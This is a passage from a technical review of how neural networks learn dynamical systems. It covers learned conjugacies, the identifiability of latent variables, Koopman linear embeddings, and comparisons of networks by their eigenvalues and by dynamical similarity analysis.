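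Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz (2021), in *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, trained an autoencoder to find h and g together. The encoder represents h, the decoder represents its inverse, and g is a short formula with adjustable coefficients. The loss penalises errors in reconstructing the current state, predicting later states, and predicting how the latent variables change. An encoder could make any g look accurate by mapping all states into a tiny interval, so in some cases they added a term that spreads the latent variables over the range from 0 to 1.

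Their most striking example is the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of turbulence. They approximated it with 14 numbers and recorded the other 13 each time the first rose through zero. The network compressed these 13 numbers into one, y, whose next value is

g(y) = 3.9653y − 3.9153y².

Up to scale, this is a logistic map with 3.9653 in place of 4. Few people would guess from the formula that it came from a model of turbulence.

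A conjugacy matches repeating trajectories one to one, so comparing them gives an independent check. Bramburger and colleagues found all the cycles of g with up to five steps, decoded them, and used the results as starting guesses for repeating solutions of the original equation, now approximated with 28 numbers. All twelve guesses led to actual repeating solutions. This is much stronger evidence than a low prediction error, but it doesn't show that every repeating solution of the full equation corresponds to a cycle of g.

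Still, the learned map can't be an exact conjugacy. The 14 equations can be run backwards, so each recorded state has only one possible predecessor, whereas the logistic map usually sends two different values to the same value. The learned map works as an approximation because the turbulent states lie in layers so thin that one number nearly describes them.

In *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps*, Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder whose middle section is fixed rather than learned. The encoded value passes through the known arcsine conjugacy, the tent map and the inverse conjugacy before it reaches the decoder. On the logistic map, the prediction error was 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary network. On the doubling map, which sends x to the fractional part of 2x and is only semiconjugate to the logistic map, the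 error was 9.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Carney and colleagues link such higher errors to the missing conjugacy, but their other results weaken that explanation. The error was only 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for a logistic map with 3.57 in place of 4. That map is not conjugate to the one inside the network, because it never produces a value above 0.8925, while the network's map reaches every value from 0 to 1. The network could still predict it if the encoder left x unchanged and the decoder multiplied by 0.8925. The loss penalizes this solution because the decoder doesn't invert the encoder, but the penalty doesn't rule it out. A low prediction error therefore doesn't prove a conjugacy, and one has to check separately that the decoder inverts the encoder.

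### Recognising a class of dynamics

Sometimes it is enough to know what kind of behaviour a system has. In *Let's Do the Time-Warp-Attend*, Moriel, Ricci and Nitzan (2023) trained a classifier to distinguish systems that settle to a point from systems that settle into a repeating cycle. The training data came from one simple oscillator, drawn as a 64 by 64 grid of arrows that show which way each state moves. They randomly warped the grid to make 10,000 examples, so that the classifier would classify by the type of motion, not its shape.

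With some noise added, the classifier averaged 87 per cent accuracy on eight kinds of system, including the original oscillator. Its accuracy was only 65 per cent on a model of how cells break down sugar, where slow spirals towards a point look much like cycles. Training without the warped copies lowered the average to 78 per cent.

However, the warping was not a conjugacy, because Moriel and colleagues moved the arrows without stretching or turning them. A change of variables also stretches and turns each arrow, as the chain rule requires. Their warping can change the periods of cycles, although they argue that it preserves them. For example, if we double all distances and leave the arrows unchanged, every cycle takes twice as long. The classifier wasn't given the arrows' lengths, so it couldn't have used the periods anyway. Two systems that it puts in the same class share a type of long-term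 behaviour but don't necessarily follow the same law.

### Comparing many networks at once

The systems being compared can also be neural networks. A recurrent network is a dynamical system because it reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) trained a single "meta-model" to imitate a collection of networks. Each network has its own short list of numbers, which sets the meta-model to imitate that network, and its own map V from the meta-model's internal states to the network's. Training adjusts the meta-model, lists and maps until both the mapped internal states and the outputs match those of each network. Networks with similar lists should then work in similar ways.

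One collection had 20 networks that judged whether film reviews were positive. Ten had trained on all the available data and ten on half of it, and their lists of numbers formed two clusters. The researchers found that the states that barely change without input lie along a line, and that favourable and unfavourable words push the state in opposite directions along it. The line had nearly the same shape throughout a cluster, but was shorter and fatter for the networks trained on less data.

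If V were an invertible conjugacy for every network in a cluster, all of those networks would be conjugate to one another. Cotler and colleagues call this reading speculative, and training doesn't require V to be invertible. The meta-model could carry extra information that V discards, and then two networks could both match it without matching each other. Their method also requires all the networks to take the same kind of input.

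### Why a failed search proves little

A map from a network's variables to position and momentum may exist even if a researcher can't find it. Carney and colleagues point out that there is no general method for finding a conjugacy between two arbitrary systems. A search covers only the maps its designer allowed, and it can get stuck. In a chaotic system, small errors also grow quickly enough to make a correct map look wrong. In the doubled rotation example, one line of algebra turns the map that failed into a correct semiconjugacy.

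A better way to rule out a conjugacy is to compare quantities that it must preserve. If the spring's motion repeats every 3.14 seconds but a network's predictions for it repeat every 3.3 seconds, no change of variables can make them match, so there is no need to search for one. Fuller comparisons use many of these invariants at once, such as the spectrum of the Koopman operator.

Sharing a few invariants is weak evidence that two systems are conjugate. A pendulum with a = −4 sin x has the same eigenvalues at rest as a spring with a = −4x, and almost the same period for small swings. But when released from 90 degrees, the pendulum takes 3.71 seconds to return, while the spring takes 3.14 seconds from any starting point.

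## How far can observations fix the variables a network learns?

Even with unlimited data, a network can predict perfectly using any of infinitely many sets of latent variables. Identifiability is the extent to which data narrow down the possible variables, and researchers express it by stating which transformations of the variables the data can't rule out. Without further assumptions, the range of these transformations is enormous, but some kinds of noise and some kinds of experiment can reduce it.

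### Why a perfect fit leaves the variables open

Suppose a network's latent variable z obeys dz/dt = f(z), and a decoder turns z into a prediction. Let φ be any smooth map with a smooth inverse, and define w = φ(z). By the chain rule,

dw/dt = φ′(z)f(z), where z = φ⁻¹(w).

This is a law for w alone. As with the spring network earlier, the decoder only has to undo φ first, and every prediction stays the same. With several latent variables, φ′ is a matrix of derivatives and the argument is unchanged. Lagemann, Lagemann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots*, use it to prove that infinitely many models fit any dataset equally well. They are interested in cases where each individual appears in the data only once, but more observations wouldn't help, because the two models agree at every moment. (In the language of conjugacy, φ is a smooth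 conjugacy between them.)

A cooling cup of coffee is a one-variable example. Let z be the coffee's temperature in degrees above room temperature, with time measured in units that make dz/dt = −z. The table gives three latent variables that a network could use for a cup that starts at z = 60.

| Latent variable | Law | Decoder | Start | One time unit later | Decoded temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
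| z | dz/dt = −z | z | 60 | 22.07 | 22.07 |
| w = ln z | dw/dt = −1 | eʷ | 4.094 | 3.094 | 22.07 |
| w = 1/z | dw/dt = w | 1/w | 0.0167 | 0.0453 | 22.07 |

The first law is exponential decay, the second is a linear decrease, and the third is exponential growth. All three would fit any recording of the coffee equally well.

One common way to constrain latent variables is to push them towards a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that is densest at its centre. Lagemann and colleagues state that, with their type of encoder, this leaves only rotations and reflections free. The Gaussian distribution alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose each point in a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud is turned about the centre by an angle, in radians, equal to the square of its distance from the centre. This swirl preserves areas and keeps every point at its original distance from the centre, so the cloud's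 distribution is unchanged. But the points (1, 0) and (2, 0), which were one unit apart, are now about three units apart, which no rotation or reflection could do. Martini and colleagues likewise point out that even an exactly Gaussian distribution would leave a great deal of freedom in their pendulum network. The encoder that Lagemann and colleagues use follows a fixed recipe, which may well pick out one of the many Gaussian encodings, but that choice would then come from the recipe and not from the data.

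### Random kicks as a ruler

Noise can narrow down the latent variables further if it acts on the system itself and not just on the measurements. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, assume that the next state is a smooth function of the present one plus Gaussian noise with the same spread in every state. They also assume that different states give different observations, and that at some state a small change in any direction changes the function's value. Two models of this kind that fit the same data can then differ only by an affine map, which can stretch, rotate, shear and shift the latent variables but can't bend them.

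The size of the random kicks can help distinguish between variables. Suppose random draughts change the coffee's temperature by about 0.1 degrees per step, however hot it is. In the variable ln z, a kick of 0.1 degrees is 0.0017 when the coffee is at 60 degrees and 0.017 when it is at 6 degrees. A model that uses ln z and assumes kicks of constant size therefore won't fit the data.

The proof is short for one variable. Let s be the present state, n the next state, g the law and q the variance of the kicks. The log-probability of n given s is

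−(n − g(s))²/2q + constant,

and differentiating once by n and once by s leaves g′(s)/q. Now suppose another model uses the variable ψ(s), with a law G and variance Q. Changing variables adds a term to the log-probability that depends only on n, and the derivative by s removes it. Since both models fit the data,

g′(s)/q = ψ′(n)·G′(ψ(s))·ψ′(s)/Q.

The left side doesn't contain n, so ψ′(n) is constant and ψ is a straight line.

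Some physical experiments meet these conditions. A spring that receives random pushes does, because after a fixed time step its position and velocity both have a Gaussian spread that doesn't depend on where it started. A microscopic bead in a fluid comes close, although the random pushes move it less near a wall, where the fluid resists its motion more. A pendulum in a clean video receives almost no random pushes, so they can't serve as a scale for measuring its variables. The theorem also compares only models that share its assumptions. A network that can let the size of the pushes vary from state to state can still learn a nonlinear transformation of the variables.

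### Separating the variables

An affine map can still mix position x and velocity v into u = x + v and w = x − v. Three theorems from 2026 rule out such mixtures under extra conditions, leaving only the order, units and zero points of the variables undetermined.

*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two environments with the same deterministic law but different noise. Within each environment, the noise in different latent variables must be independent. Between environments, the variance of the noise must change by a different factor for each variable.

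For example, suppose two variables receive independent kicks, with variances 1 and 1 in a calm environment and 4 and 9 in a rough one. An alternative pair of variables is their sum and difference, each divided by √2. In the calm environment, the new variables also receive independent kicks of variance 1, so calm data can't rule them out. In the rough environment, their kicks have a covariance of −2.5, which violates the independence condition. If the rough variances had been 4 and 4, the covariance would have been zero and the rough data couldn't have ruled out the new variables either.

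Simulations support this. With five latent variables and a nonlinear law, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.998 with the true ones. The correlation fell to 0.73 with a single environment, and to 0.75 with two environments in which every variance changed by the same factor.

To use this theorem, an experimenter would have to add noise unevenly. Warming the fluid around a bead wouldn't work, because it strengthens the kicks by the same factor in every direction. A more serious limitation in mechanics is that the theorem, which is about continuous time, requires a direct random kick to every latent variable. A random force changes a mass's velocity directly but its position only through the velocity, so the theorem doesn't cover a shaken spring or pendulum, and no change of variables can fix that. It does cover a bead in a fluid so thick that its velocity dies away almost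 at once, because position is then the whole state.

Wang and colleagues also tried their method on 16 channels of acceleration data from the Hardanger Bridge, a suspension bridge in Norway. They used smooth and turbulent air at similar wind speeds as the two environments. Nobody knows the bridge's true latent variables, so they measured how well ten training runs agreed. The average correlation between runs was 0.81, compared with 0.66 when they merged the environments and 0.60 when they shuffled the labels. Separating the environments evidently made training more repeatable, but the runs could still agree on the wrong variables. The bridge also may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because wind is a force.

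In some systems, the contrast comes from switching between modes of behaviour. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for these systems in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*. The latent variables are fixed up to an affine map if the modes last long enough and differ enough, and some technical conditions hold. That map cannot mix the variables if, for every two of them, the noise also changes by different factors between some pair of modes.

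They tested their method on 10,000 synthetic videos of a ball bouncing in a square box, with one mode for each of its four directions of travel. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 1.00 for identifying the mode in frames it had seen and 0.93 in frames it had to predict. A version whose switching ignored the ball's position scored only 0.36 on the predicted frames. These scores measure how well the method identified the modes, not whether it found the right coordinates. In a symmetrical box, the horizontal and vertical noise would probably be the same in all four modes, so the theorem would fix the ball's coordinates only up to an affine map. A motor that vibrates differently at each speed would be a better candidate for fixing the coordinates more tightly.

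The third theorem, by Tolle and colleagues, relies on hard interventions, which set a latent variable to a value that doesn't depend on its past. It rules out mixtures if, for every pair of variables, some intervention sets one and leaves the other alone. For a randomly pushed spring, catching the mass wherever it is and releasing it at a chosen velocity is the only type of intervention needed. The velocity then no longer depends on the past, but the position still does. The mixed variables u and w would both still depend on the past, so the intervention shows that they are mixtures.

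Tolle and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with two resting states, using between zero and about 600 interventions. As the number of interventions rose, the accuracy of the learned latent variables went from near chance to nearly perfect. The network reconstructed its observations very well even when its latent variables were wrong. Forecasts made from the initial state alone were a much better guide to whether the latent variables were right. Varying the strength of the interventions helped more than varying their timing.

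Random kicks may not be essential. In *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026), the latent state follows a deterministic law, and the network infers the conditions of each experiment from a few example trajectories. For a pendulum, the conditions might include its length. Ye and colleagues report that the state, the conditions and the law are then identifiable together. A physics laboratory could easily collect such data, since it would only need several versions of the same apparatus.

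### Counting variables from video

The number of independent variables is fixed even when the choice of variables is open, because a smooth map with a smooth inverse can't turn two independent variables into three. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find this number from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, then looked at how its activations were spread out. If the activations lie on a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling r gives four times as many neighbours if d is 2 and sixteen times if d is 4.

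The estimates matched the known answers after rounding to the nearest even number. Chen and colleagues justify the rounding by noting that positions and velocities come in pairs. They supplied this fact from mechanics themselves, and rounding to an even number would give the wrong answer for the coffee, which has one variable. Rounding can also hide large errors. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, reran the method with a 64-number latent layer and got 4.46 for an elastic double pendulum, which has 6 variables. Their own method gave 6.00. For the flame, whose true number of variables is unknown, the rerun gave 10.4 and their own method gave 8.0.

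After estimating the number of variables, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to compress the first network's activations into exactly that many. They then trained a five-layer network to recover familiar quantities from the compressed variables. For a single pendulum, the typical errors were about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. The errors were at least three times as large when the two leading principal components of the first network's activations were used instead. The compressed variables therefore contained information about the angle and angular velocity, but they were hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues searched for formulas expressing them in terms of these two quantities and found none that worked. The variables also jumped abruptly from one moment to the next, while the pendulum moved smoothly.

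To get more readable variables, Zhang and colleagues penalised rapid changes over time. (Other ways of making variables readable belong with the methods for translating them.) On the single pendulum, the error of the best formula fell from 0.34 to 0.006. The formula for one of the new variables was

(0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26,

where θ is the pendulum's angle. That is a smooth function of the angle, but no physicist would have chosen it. A preference for smoothness removes the jumps, and infinitely many smooth variables remain.

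### Heliocentric angles

A stronger preference can lead a network to variables that people recognise. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues described SciNet, a network with two latent variables, which they trained on simulated data to predict later directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth from earlier ones. After training, each latent variable was a weighted sum of two heliocentric angles, the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The learned variables therefore resembled those of the Copernican system, which also describes the planets' motion relative to the Sun.

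The design of the network explains much of this result. Iten and colleagues required each latent variable to change by a constant amount at every time step. In their simulation, the heliocentric angles and any weighted sum of them meet this requirement, but most other variables don't. If an angle goes from 1 to 1.1 to 1.2, its square rises by 0.21 and then by 0.23. The direction of Mars as seen from Earth changes even less steadily, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The requirement therefore ruled out nonlinear changes such as squaring but allowed weighted sums, which are what the network learned. The network did have to learn how to convert Earth-based observations into these sums without any heliocentric data, but the researchers had already supplied the idea that the right variables change steadily.

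### The phase space of a real pendulum

Martini and colleagues imposed less on their pendulum network, which they call DySIB. They found the number of variables by training networks of different sizes and measuring how much information the latent variables carried about their own near future. The amount rose until there were two latent variables and then levelled off. With eight latent variables, the states still lay close to a two-dimensional surface. The same measurement showed that the network needed two video frames to determine the state, because one frame was enough for the angle but not for the angular velocity.

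Probes could accurately read the angle from networks trained on only four to eight videos, but the angular velocity required about 256.

The ring-shaped picture described earlier came from two latent variables and all 1,000 training videos. It matched a standard drawing of the pendulum's phase space up to a rotation and a reflection. It included the resting state at the bottom of the swing, the unstable balance point at the top, and the boundary between swinging back and forth and going all the way round. Martini and colleagues do not claim that the network got the periods or the energy right.

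Nothing in the training objective required so close a match, but Martini and colleagues partly chose how to draw the phase space. A pendulum's phase space is a cylinder, with the angle running around it and the angular velocity along it. They flattened the cylinder into a ring before making the comparison, because training pushes the latent variables towards a round cloud. The hole in the middle and the two kinds of motion around it come from the pendulum, while the circular outline probably comes more from the training.

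### Which properties are facts about the system?

A property of the learned variables is a fact about the system if every transformation that remains free preserves it.

| Property | Any smooth invertible map | Affine map | Reordering, rescaling and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of independent variables | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Topology, such as holes and loops | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Resting states, their stability, and periods | Kept | Kept | Kept |
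| Straight lines and midpoints | Can change | Kept | Kept |
| Which quantities have a variable to themselves | Can change | Can change | Kept |
| Order, units and zero points | Can change | Can change | Can change |

For a network trained on clean recordings with no special assumptions, only the first three rows describe facts about the system. The fourth and fifth can also describe facts if the experiment includes the right kind of noise or intervention and the model accounts for it, but the last row is always a convention.

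Even the number of variables and the topology of the state space can be hard to read off a network. The number of variables a method finds depends on what the recordings cover. If every video shows a frictionless pendulum swinging with the same energy, its states form a single loop, and a correct method will find one dimension instead of two. A network with too few latent variables can also distort the topology. The position of a clock hand is one-dimensional, but no single number can label every position without a jump somewhere, as from 359 degrees to 0. A network with one latent variable therefore has to include a jump that isn't in the clock's motion. The jumps in the variables that Chen and colleagues found had a different cause, because two numbers are enough to label every state of a pendulum without a jump.

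Distances, angles and the shapes of clusters in a plot of latent variables are mostly accidents of training. If they match across several training runs, the most likely reason is that the runs used the same architecture and penalty. To compare networks fairly, Martini and colleagues suggest converting each one to standard coordinates. Their candidate is the normal modes, the independent patterns of motion in the linear part of the learned law. They leave open whether these modes would be enough for nonlinear systems in general.

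## Can a nonlinear law be stored as a linear one?

The spring's law is linear, so doubling the starting position and velocity doubles the whole motion. Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers on oscillators of this kind, whose next state can be computed by multiplying the current state by a single matrix. A pendulum's law is nonlinear because it contains sin x, which doesn't double when x does. In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed how to rewrite nonlinear motion as linear motion, though this usually takes infinitely many variables. A network can store only finitely many, but for some laws a few are enough.

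### Following functions instead of states

Let f be the rule that advances a system by one time step, and let g be any function of the state, such as the energy or the square of the position. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new function, whose value at a state x is the value g will have one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(f(x)).

K is linear even if f isn't. Evaluating the sum of two functions one step ahead gives the same result as evaluating each one step ahead and then adding.

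Suppose a positive number x is squared at every step. K turns x into x², x² into x⁴, x⁴ into x⁸ and so on, which means that following x in this way takes infinitely many functions. But ln(x²) = 2 ln x, so the logarithm of x doubles at each step, and a linear law needs only that one variable.

If K only multiplies a function by a constant, the function is an eigenfunction and the constant is its eigenvalue. In continuous time, an eigenfunction φ obeys dφ/dt = sφ, so it is multiplied by eˢᵗ over a time t. From here on, "eigenvalue" means s. A negative s gives decay and an imaginary one gives oscillation. For the spring of stiffness 4, the function 2x + iv is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −2i, which corresponds to the spring's frequency of 2 radians per second. Energy, like any conserved quantity, has eigenvalue 0. The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue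 is the sum of theirs.

### An example that closes

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, work through what has become a standard example:

dx₁/dt = μx₁,  dx₂/dt = λ(x₂ − x₁²).

The only nonlinear term is x₁². Make it a third variable, y = x₁². By the chain rule, dy/dt = 2x₁·μx₁ = 2μy, so the system becomes

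dx₁/dt = μx₁,  dx₂/dt = λx₂ − λy,  dy/dt = 2μy.

This is exactly linear, but most nonlinear laws are harder to make linear. If dx/dt = −x², for example, the rate of change of x² contains x³, the rate of change of x³ contains x⁴, and so on without end.

To find an eigenfunction that involves x₂, try φ = x₂ − bx₁². Its rate of change is λx₂ − (λ + 2μb)x₁², and for an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ this has to equal λx₂ − λbx₁². So λ + 2μb = λb, which gives

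b = λ/(λ − 2μ),  φ = x₂ − λx₁²/(λ − 2μ).

With μ = −0.05 and λ = −1, b is 1.111. Start from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and move forward by one unit of time:

| Quantity | Start | Factor | One time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | e^(−0.05) = 0.951 | 0.951 |
| x₁² | 1 | e^(−0.1) = 0.905 | 0.905 |
| φ | −1.111 | e^(−1) = 0.368 | −0.409 |

Solving the definition of φ for x₂ gives x₂ = −0.409 + 1.111 × 0.905 = 0.597. The original equations give the same value. Since x₁ = e^(−0.05t), the second equation becomes dx₂/dt = e^(−0.1t) − x₂. Its solution is x₂ = (e^(−0.1t) − e^(−t))/0.9, which is 0.597 at t = 1.

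The change of variables to (x₁, φ) is smooth and invertible, so this nonlinear system is smoothly conjugate to a linear one. A network that stored x₁ and φ would have the correct law, but a probe for the nonlinear term in the textbook equation might find nothing corresponding to it in the network's computation of the next state.

### How a network finds such variables

In *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017) trained networks to find these variables from trajectories. They used an autoencoder in which a matrix between the encoder and the decoder advances the latent variables by one time step. The loss penalises errors in reconstructing the state, predicting later states and advancing the latent variables, as in Bramburger and colleagues' later work, but here the law for the latent variables has to be linear.

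Trained on 5,000 trajectories from the standard example, the network found one nearly linear function and one quadratic function, matching the formulas for x₁ and φ. It also found the correct eigenvalues.

The pendulum was harder because its frequency falls as its energy rises, while a fixed matrix has a fixed set of frequencies. Lusch and colleagues added an auxiliary network that computes the frequency from the distance of the two latent variables from the origin. The matrix then rotates the latent variables by the corresponding angle. The learned frequency ranged from about 0.95 for small swings to 0.4 for the largest, close to the exact values of 1 and 0.39. The distance from the origin closely followed the energy.

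The resulting dynamics are linear only at a fixed energy, although Lusch and colleagues describe them as linear. If you double both latent variables, the frequency changes, so the later state doesn't double. The network found something closer to action-angle variables, in which an angle grows steadily at a rate that depends on the action. Physicists have long used this form of the pendulum's law, but it is still nonlinear.

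### When no finite version is exact

The fixed matrix could not have worked because the duration of a pendulum's swing depends on its energy. Suppose a continuous eigenfunction of the frictionless pendulum oscillates at a fixed frequency. After one full swing, the pendulum returns to its starting state, so the eigenfunction must return to its starting value. Either the eigenfunction is zero throughout that swing, or the swing lasts a whole number of the eigenfunction's periods. Since the duration of a swing changes continuously with energy, the second option is possible only at isolated energies, and continuity forces the eigenfunction to be zero there as well. Eigenfunctions that grow or decay fail because they could never return to their starting values. This leaves only functions of the energy, which don't determine where the pendulum is.

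Some nonlinear systems with several isolated fixed points have an exact finite linear version that includes the original state variables. Brunton and colleagues had argued that this was impossible because every finite linear system has a single fixed point, but some have a whole line or plane of them. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) used such a system to construct a counterexample in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*. They started with a three-dimensional linear system in which every point on a vertical line is fixed. They then built a curved surface that is made of complete trajectories and crosses the line only twice. Motion on this surface is a nonlinear system with two isolated fixed points, and it is contained in the linear system. By adding dimensions, they could include the state variables too.

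Some trajectories on that surface run off to infinity, and this is essential. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, consider systems whose trajectories all stay bounded and can settle into more than one final behaviour, such as different resting points or cycles. If the final behaviours can be listed one by one, any continuous map into a finite linear system sends them all to the same place.

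Their simplest example is dx/dt = x² − 1, which has fixed points at −1 and 1. Below 1, the variable z = (x + 1)/(x − 1) obeys dz/dt = −2z exactly, but it is undefined at x = 1. No other choice of variables solves this problem. A state just below 1 eventually approaches −1, while a state at 1 stays there. A continuous encoder gives these two states nearly equal starting values, and in a linear system two bounded trajectories that start close together stay close together. The encoder must therefore give −1 and 1 the same value, so no decoder could distinguish them.

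Liu and colleagues apply the result to a damped Duffing oscillator, which can come to rest in either of two positions. The result also covers a pendulum with friction, which can hang at the bottom or balance at the top. They also prove that, with a short enough time step and enough training data, no continuous encoder that keeps the final behaviours apart can satisfy the linear law at every sample. A network like Lusch and colleagues' would then have to trade linearity against reconstruction.

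One way around this is to let the variables jump at the boundaries between regions. *Data-Driven Operator Theoretic Methods for Phase Space Learning and Analysis* (Nandanoori, Sinha and Yeung, 2021) combines linear models of separate regions into a global one. The global model can be accurate everywhere, but the boundaries must be given or learned.

### Spurious eigenvalues

To estimate Koopman eigenvalues from data, researchers usually choose N functions of the state, record their values at successive times, and fit the N × N matrix that best predicts the next values from the present ones. That matrix has N eigenvalues even if the true next values are not linear combinations of the present ones, so some of the eigenvalues may be artifacts of the fit rather than properties of the system. Noise and short recordings add to the problem.

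For example, we can fit the linear law a = −kx to a pendulum that obeys a = −sin x, using least squares over evenly spaced positions, and take √k as the frequency.

| Positions used (radians) | Fitted frequency | Typical error, relative to typical acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.99 | 1% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 56% |

By the argument above, neither frequency belongs to a continuous eigenfunction of the pendulum. The second column gives one warning, because a true eigenvalue shouldn't change with the sampled region. The third column is a crude residual, a measure of how badly the supposed law fails. To test a candidate eigenfunction, one would compare its value at the next time step with the value predicted from its eigenvalue, preferably on fresh data. One can also check that the square of the candidate has twice the eigenvalue.

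A small residual doesn't show that a linear model has captured a nonlinear law. The model fitted to small swings appears very accurate over one swing, but after about 40 swings it is half a cycle out of step with a pendulum whose swings are tiny.

An accurate finite linear model can be the law itself or only a fit to one region, and accuracy within that region can't distinguish the two. In the standard example, the linear equations hold at every state, so a matrix learned near the origin is still right at x₁ = 100. For the pendulum, every useful finite linear model must eventually fail. With an unknown system, the practical test is to run the model, without refitting it, for longer and outside the region where it was fitted, though passing wouldn't prove that it holds everywhere.

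### Comparing systems by their eigenvalues

Koopman eigenvalues offer a way to compare two systems without first finding the map between them. Suppose h is a conjugacy from a system with rule f to one with rule g, and φ is an eigenfunction of the second whose value changes by a factor c at each step. Then

φ(h(f(x))) = φ(g(h(x))) = cφ(h(x)).

So φ(h(x)) is an eigenfunction of the first system with the same eigenvalue. If h and its inverse are both smooth, the two systems have the same set of eigenvalues for smooth eigenfunctions.

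Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, used this to compare how networks train, treating the weights as a state that changes at each training step. They first tested it on two optimisation methods already known to be conjugate. To judge whether two sets of eigenvalues differed, they measured the distance between the sets, then shuffled eigenvalues between them and measured it again. For the conjugate methods, 25 per cent of shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so there was no evidence of a difference. When they compared either method with a third, unrelated one, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one.

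They then trained networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Judging by the eigenvalues, the 10-unit networks seemed to train more like the 40-unit networks than the 5-unit networks did. But the shuffle test wasn't significant for either comparison, and failing to find a difference isn't evidence of conjugacy.

The same system can have different lists of eigenvalues, depending on the functions chosen to describe it. In the standard example, the variables x₁ and φ give the eigenvalues −0.05 and −1. Adding x₁² gives a third, −0.1, which is twice the first. Redman and colleagues suggest that if one system's eigenvalues are a subset of another's, the first may be a simplified version of the second, but here both lists describe the same system.

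### When equal spectra mislead

Redman and colleagues cite a theorem that two systems approaching stable fixed points are topologically conjugate if and only if they have the same Koopman eigenvalues. Both directions of this equivalence need qualifying. The systems x' = −x and y' = −3y are topologically conjugate, as the cube map showed, but their basic smooth eigenfunctions, x and y, have eigenvalues −1 and −3.

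Two linear systems can have the same eigenvalues even though no smooth change of variables turns one into the other. For example, two separate cups of coffee that each cool at rate 1 and a damped spring with a = −x − 2v both have −1 as a repeated eigenvalue. The ratio of the cups' temperatures above the room never changes, whereas the spring's position and velocity mix as they decay. Equal eigenvalues guarantee that a change of variables relates two matrices only if both matrices have a full set of independent eigenvectors, and the spring's doesn't.

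Frictionless pendulums are a harder case. Making gravity four times as strong halves the time a small swing takes, so the pendulums under weaker and stronger gravity are not conjugate. Yet for both, the only continuous eigenfunctions are functions of the energy, with eigenvalue 0, so comparing these eigenvalues can't distinguish them. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't apply to systems like this, whose frequencies form a continuous range.

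Even the complete Koopman operator can fail to distinguish two systems. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, give an example based on endless random sequences, where each time step shifts the sequence by one place. One system's sequences use two symbols and the other's use three. A kind of rotation in the space of functions turns one Koopman operator exactly into the other. But the first system has two states that never change, the two constant sequences, and the second has three. No conjugacy exists, because it would have to match these states one to one.

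### Dynamical similarity analysis

A popular method compares whole matrices instead of lists of eigenvalues. In dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced for comparing neural networks, one records each network's activations over time, expands them into more variables, often by adding earlier values, and fits a matrix that predicts the next step. The distance between two networks is the smallest difference between their matrices, A and B, after the best rotation or reflection Q:

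distance = min over Q of ‖A − QBQ⁻¹‖.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) offers a faster version of dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) and presents it as an estimate of topological conjugacy. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies DSA to models trained on 12 cognitive tasks, with only six time steps per trial.

Most changes of variables, however, are not rotations or reflections. The spring's matrix for x and v has rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0). If we measure position in half-metres, the rows become (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Both matrices describe the same spring and have eigenvalues 2i and −2i. But rotations and reflections preserve the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is 17 for the first matrix and 8 for the second. Applied directly to these matrices, the formula would give a difference caused only by the change of units.

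Godara and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted the matrices to data. They took systems in which a number shrinks steadily towards ½ and relabelled the states with smooth, wavy maps, so that each new system was conjugate to its original. The DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger. Their alternative distance allows only alignments that come from a map between states, and it never exceeded about 0.08.

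That alternative had a large advantage because Godara and colleagues gave it a family of candidate maps that included the right one. They say they wanted to isolate the mathematical problem, not provide an automatic method. A researcher studying a network with an unfamiliar encoding would still have to decide which maps to try.

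## What do networks that recognise phases of matter learn?

Physicists have trained networks to recognise a material's phase from snapshots. They often already know which quantity distinguishes the phases, so they can compare it with what a network computes. Some networks learned that quantity or a function of it. Others relied on a proxy that separates the phases on a small lattice but would vanish on an infinite one.

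### Recognising a magnet

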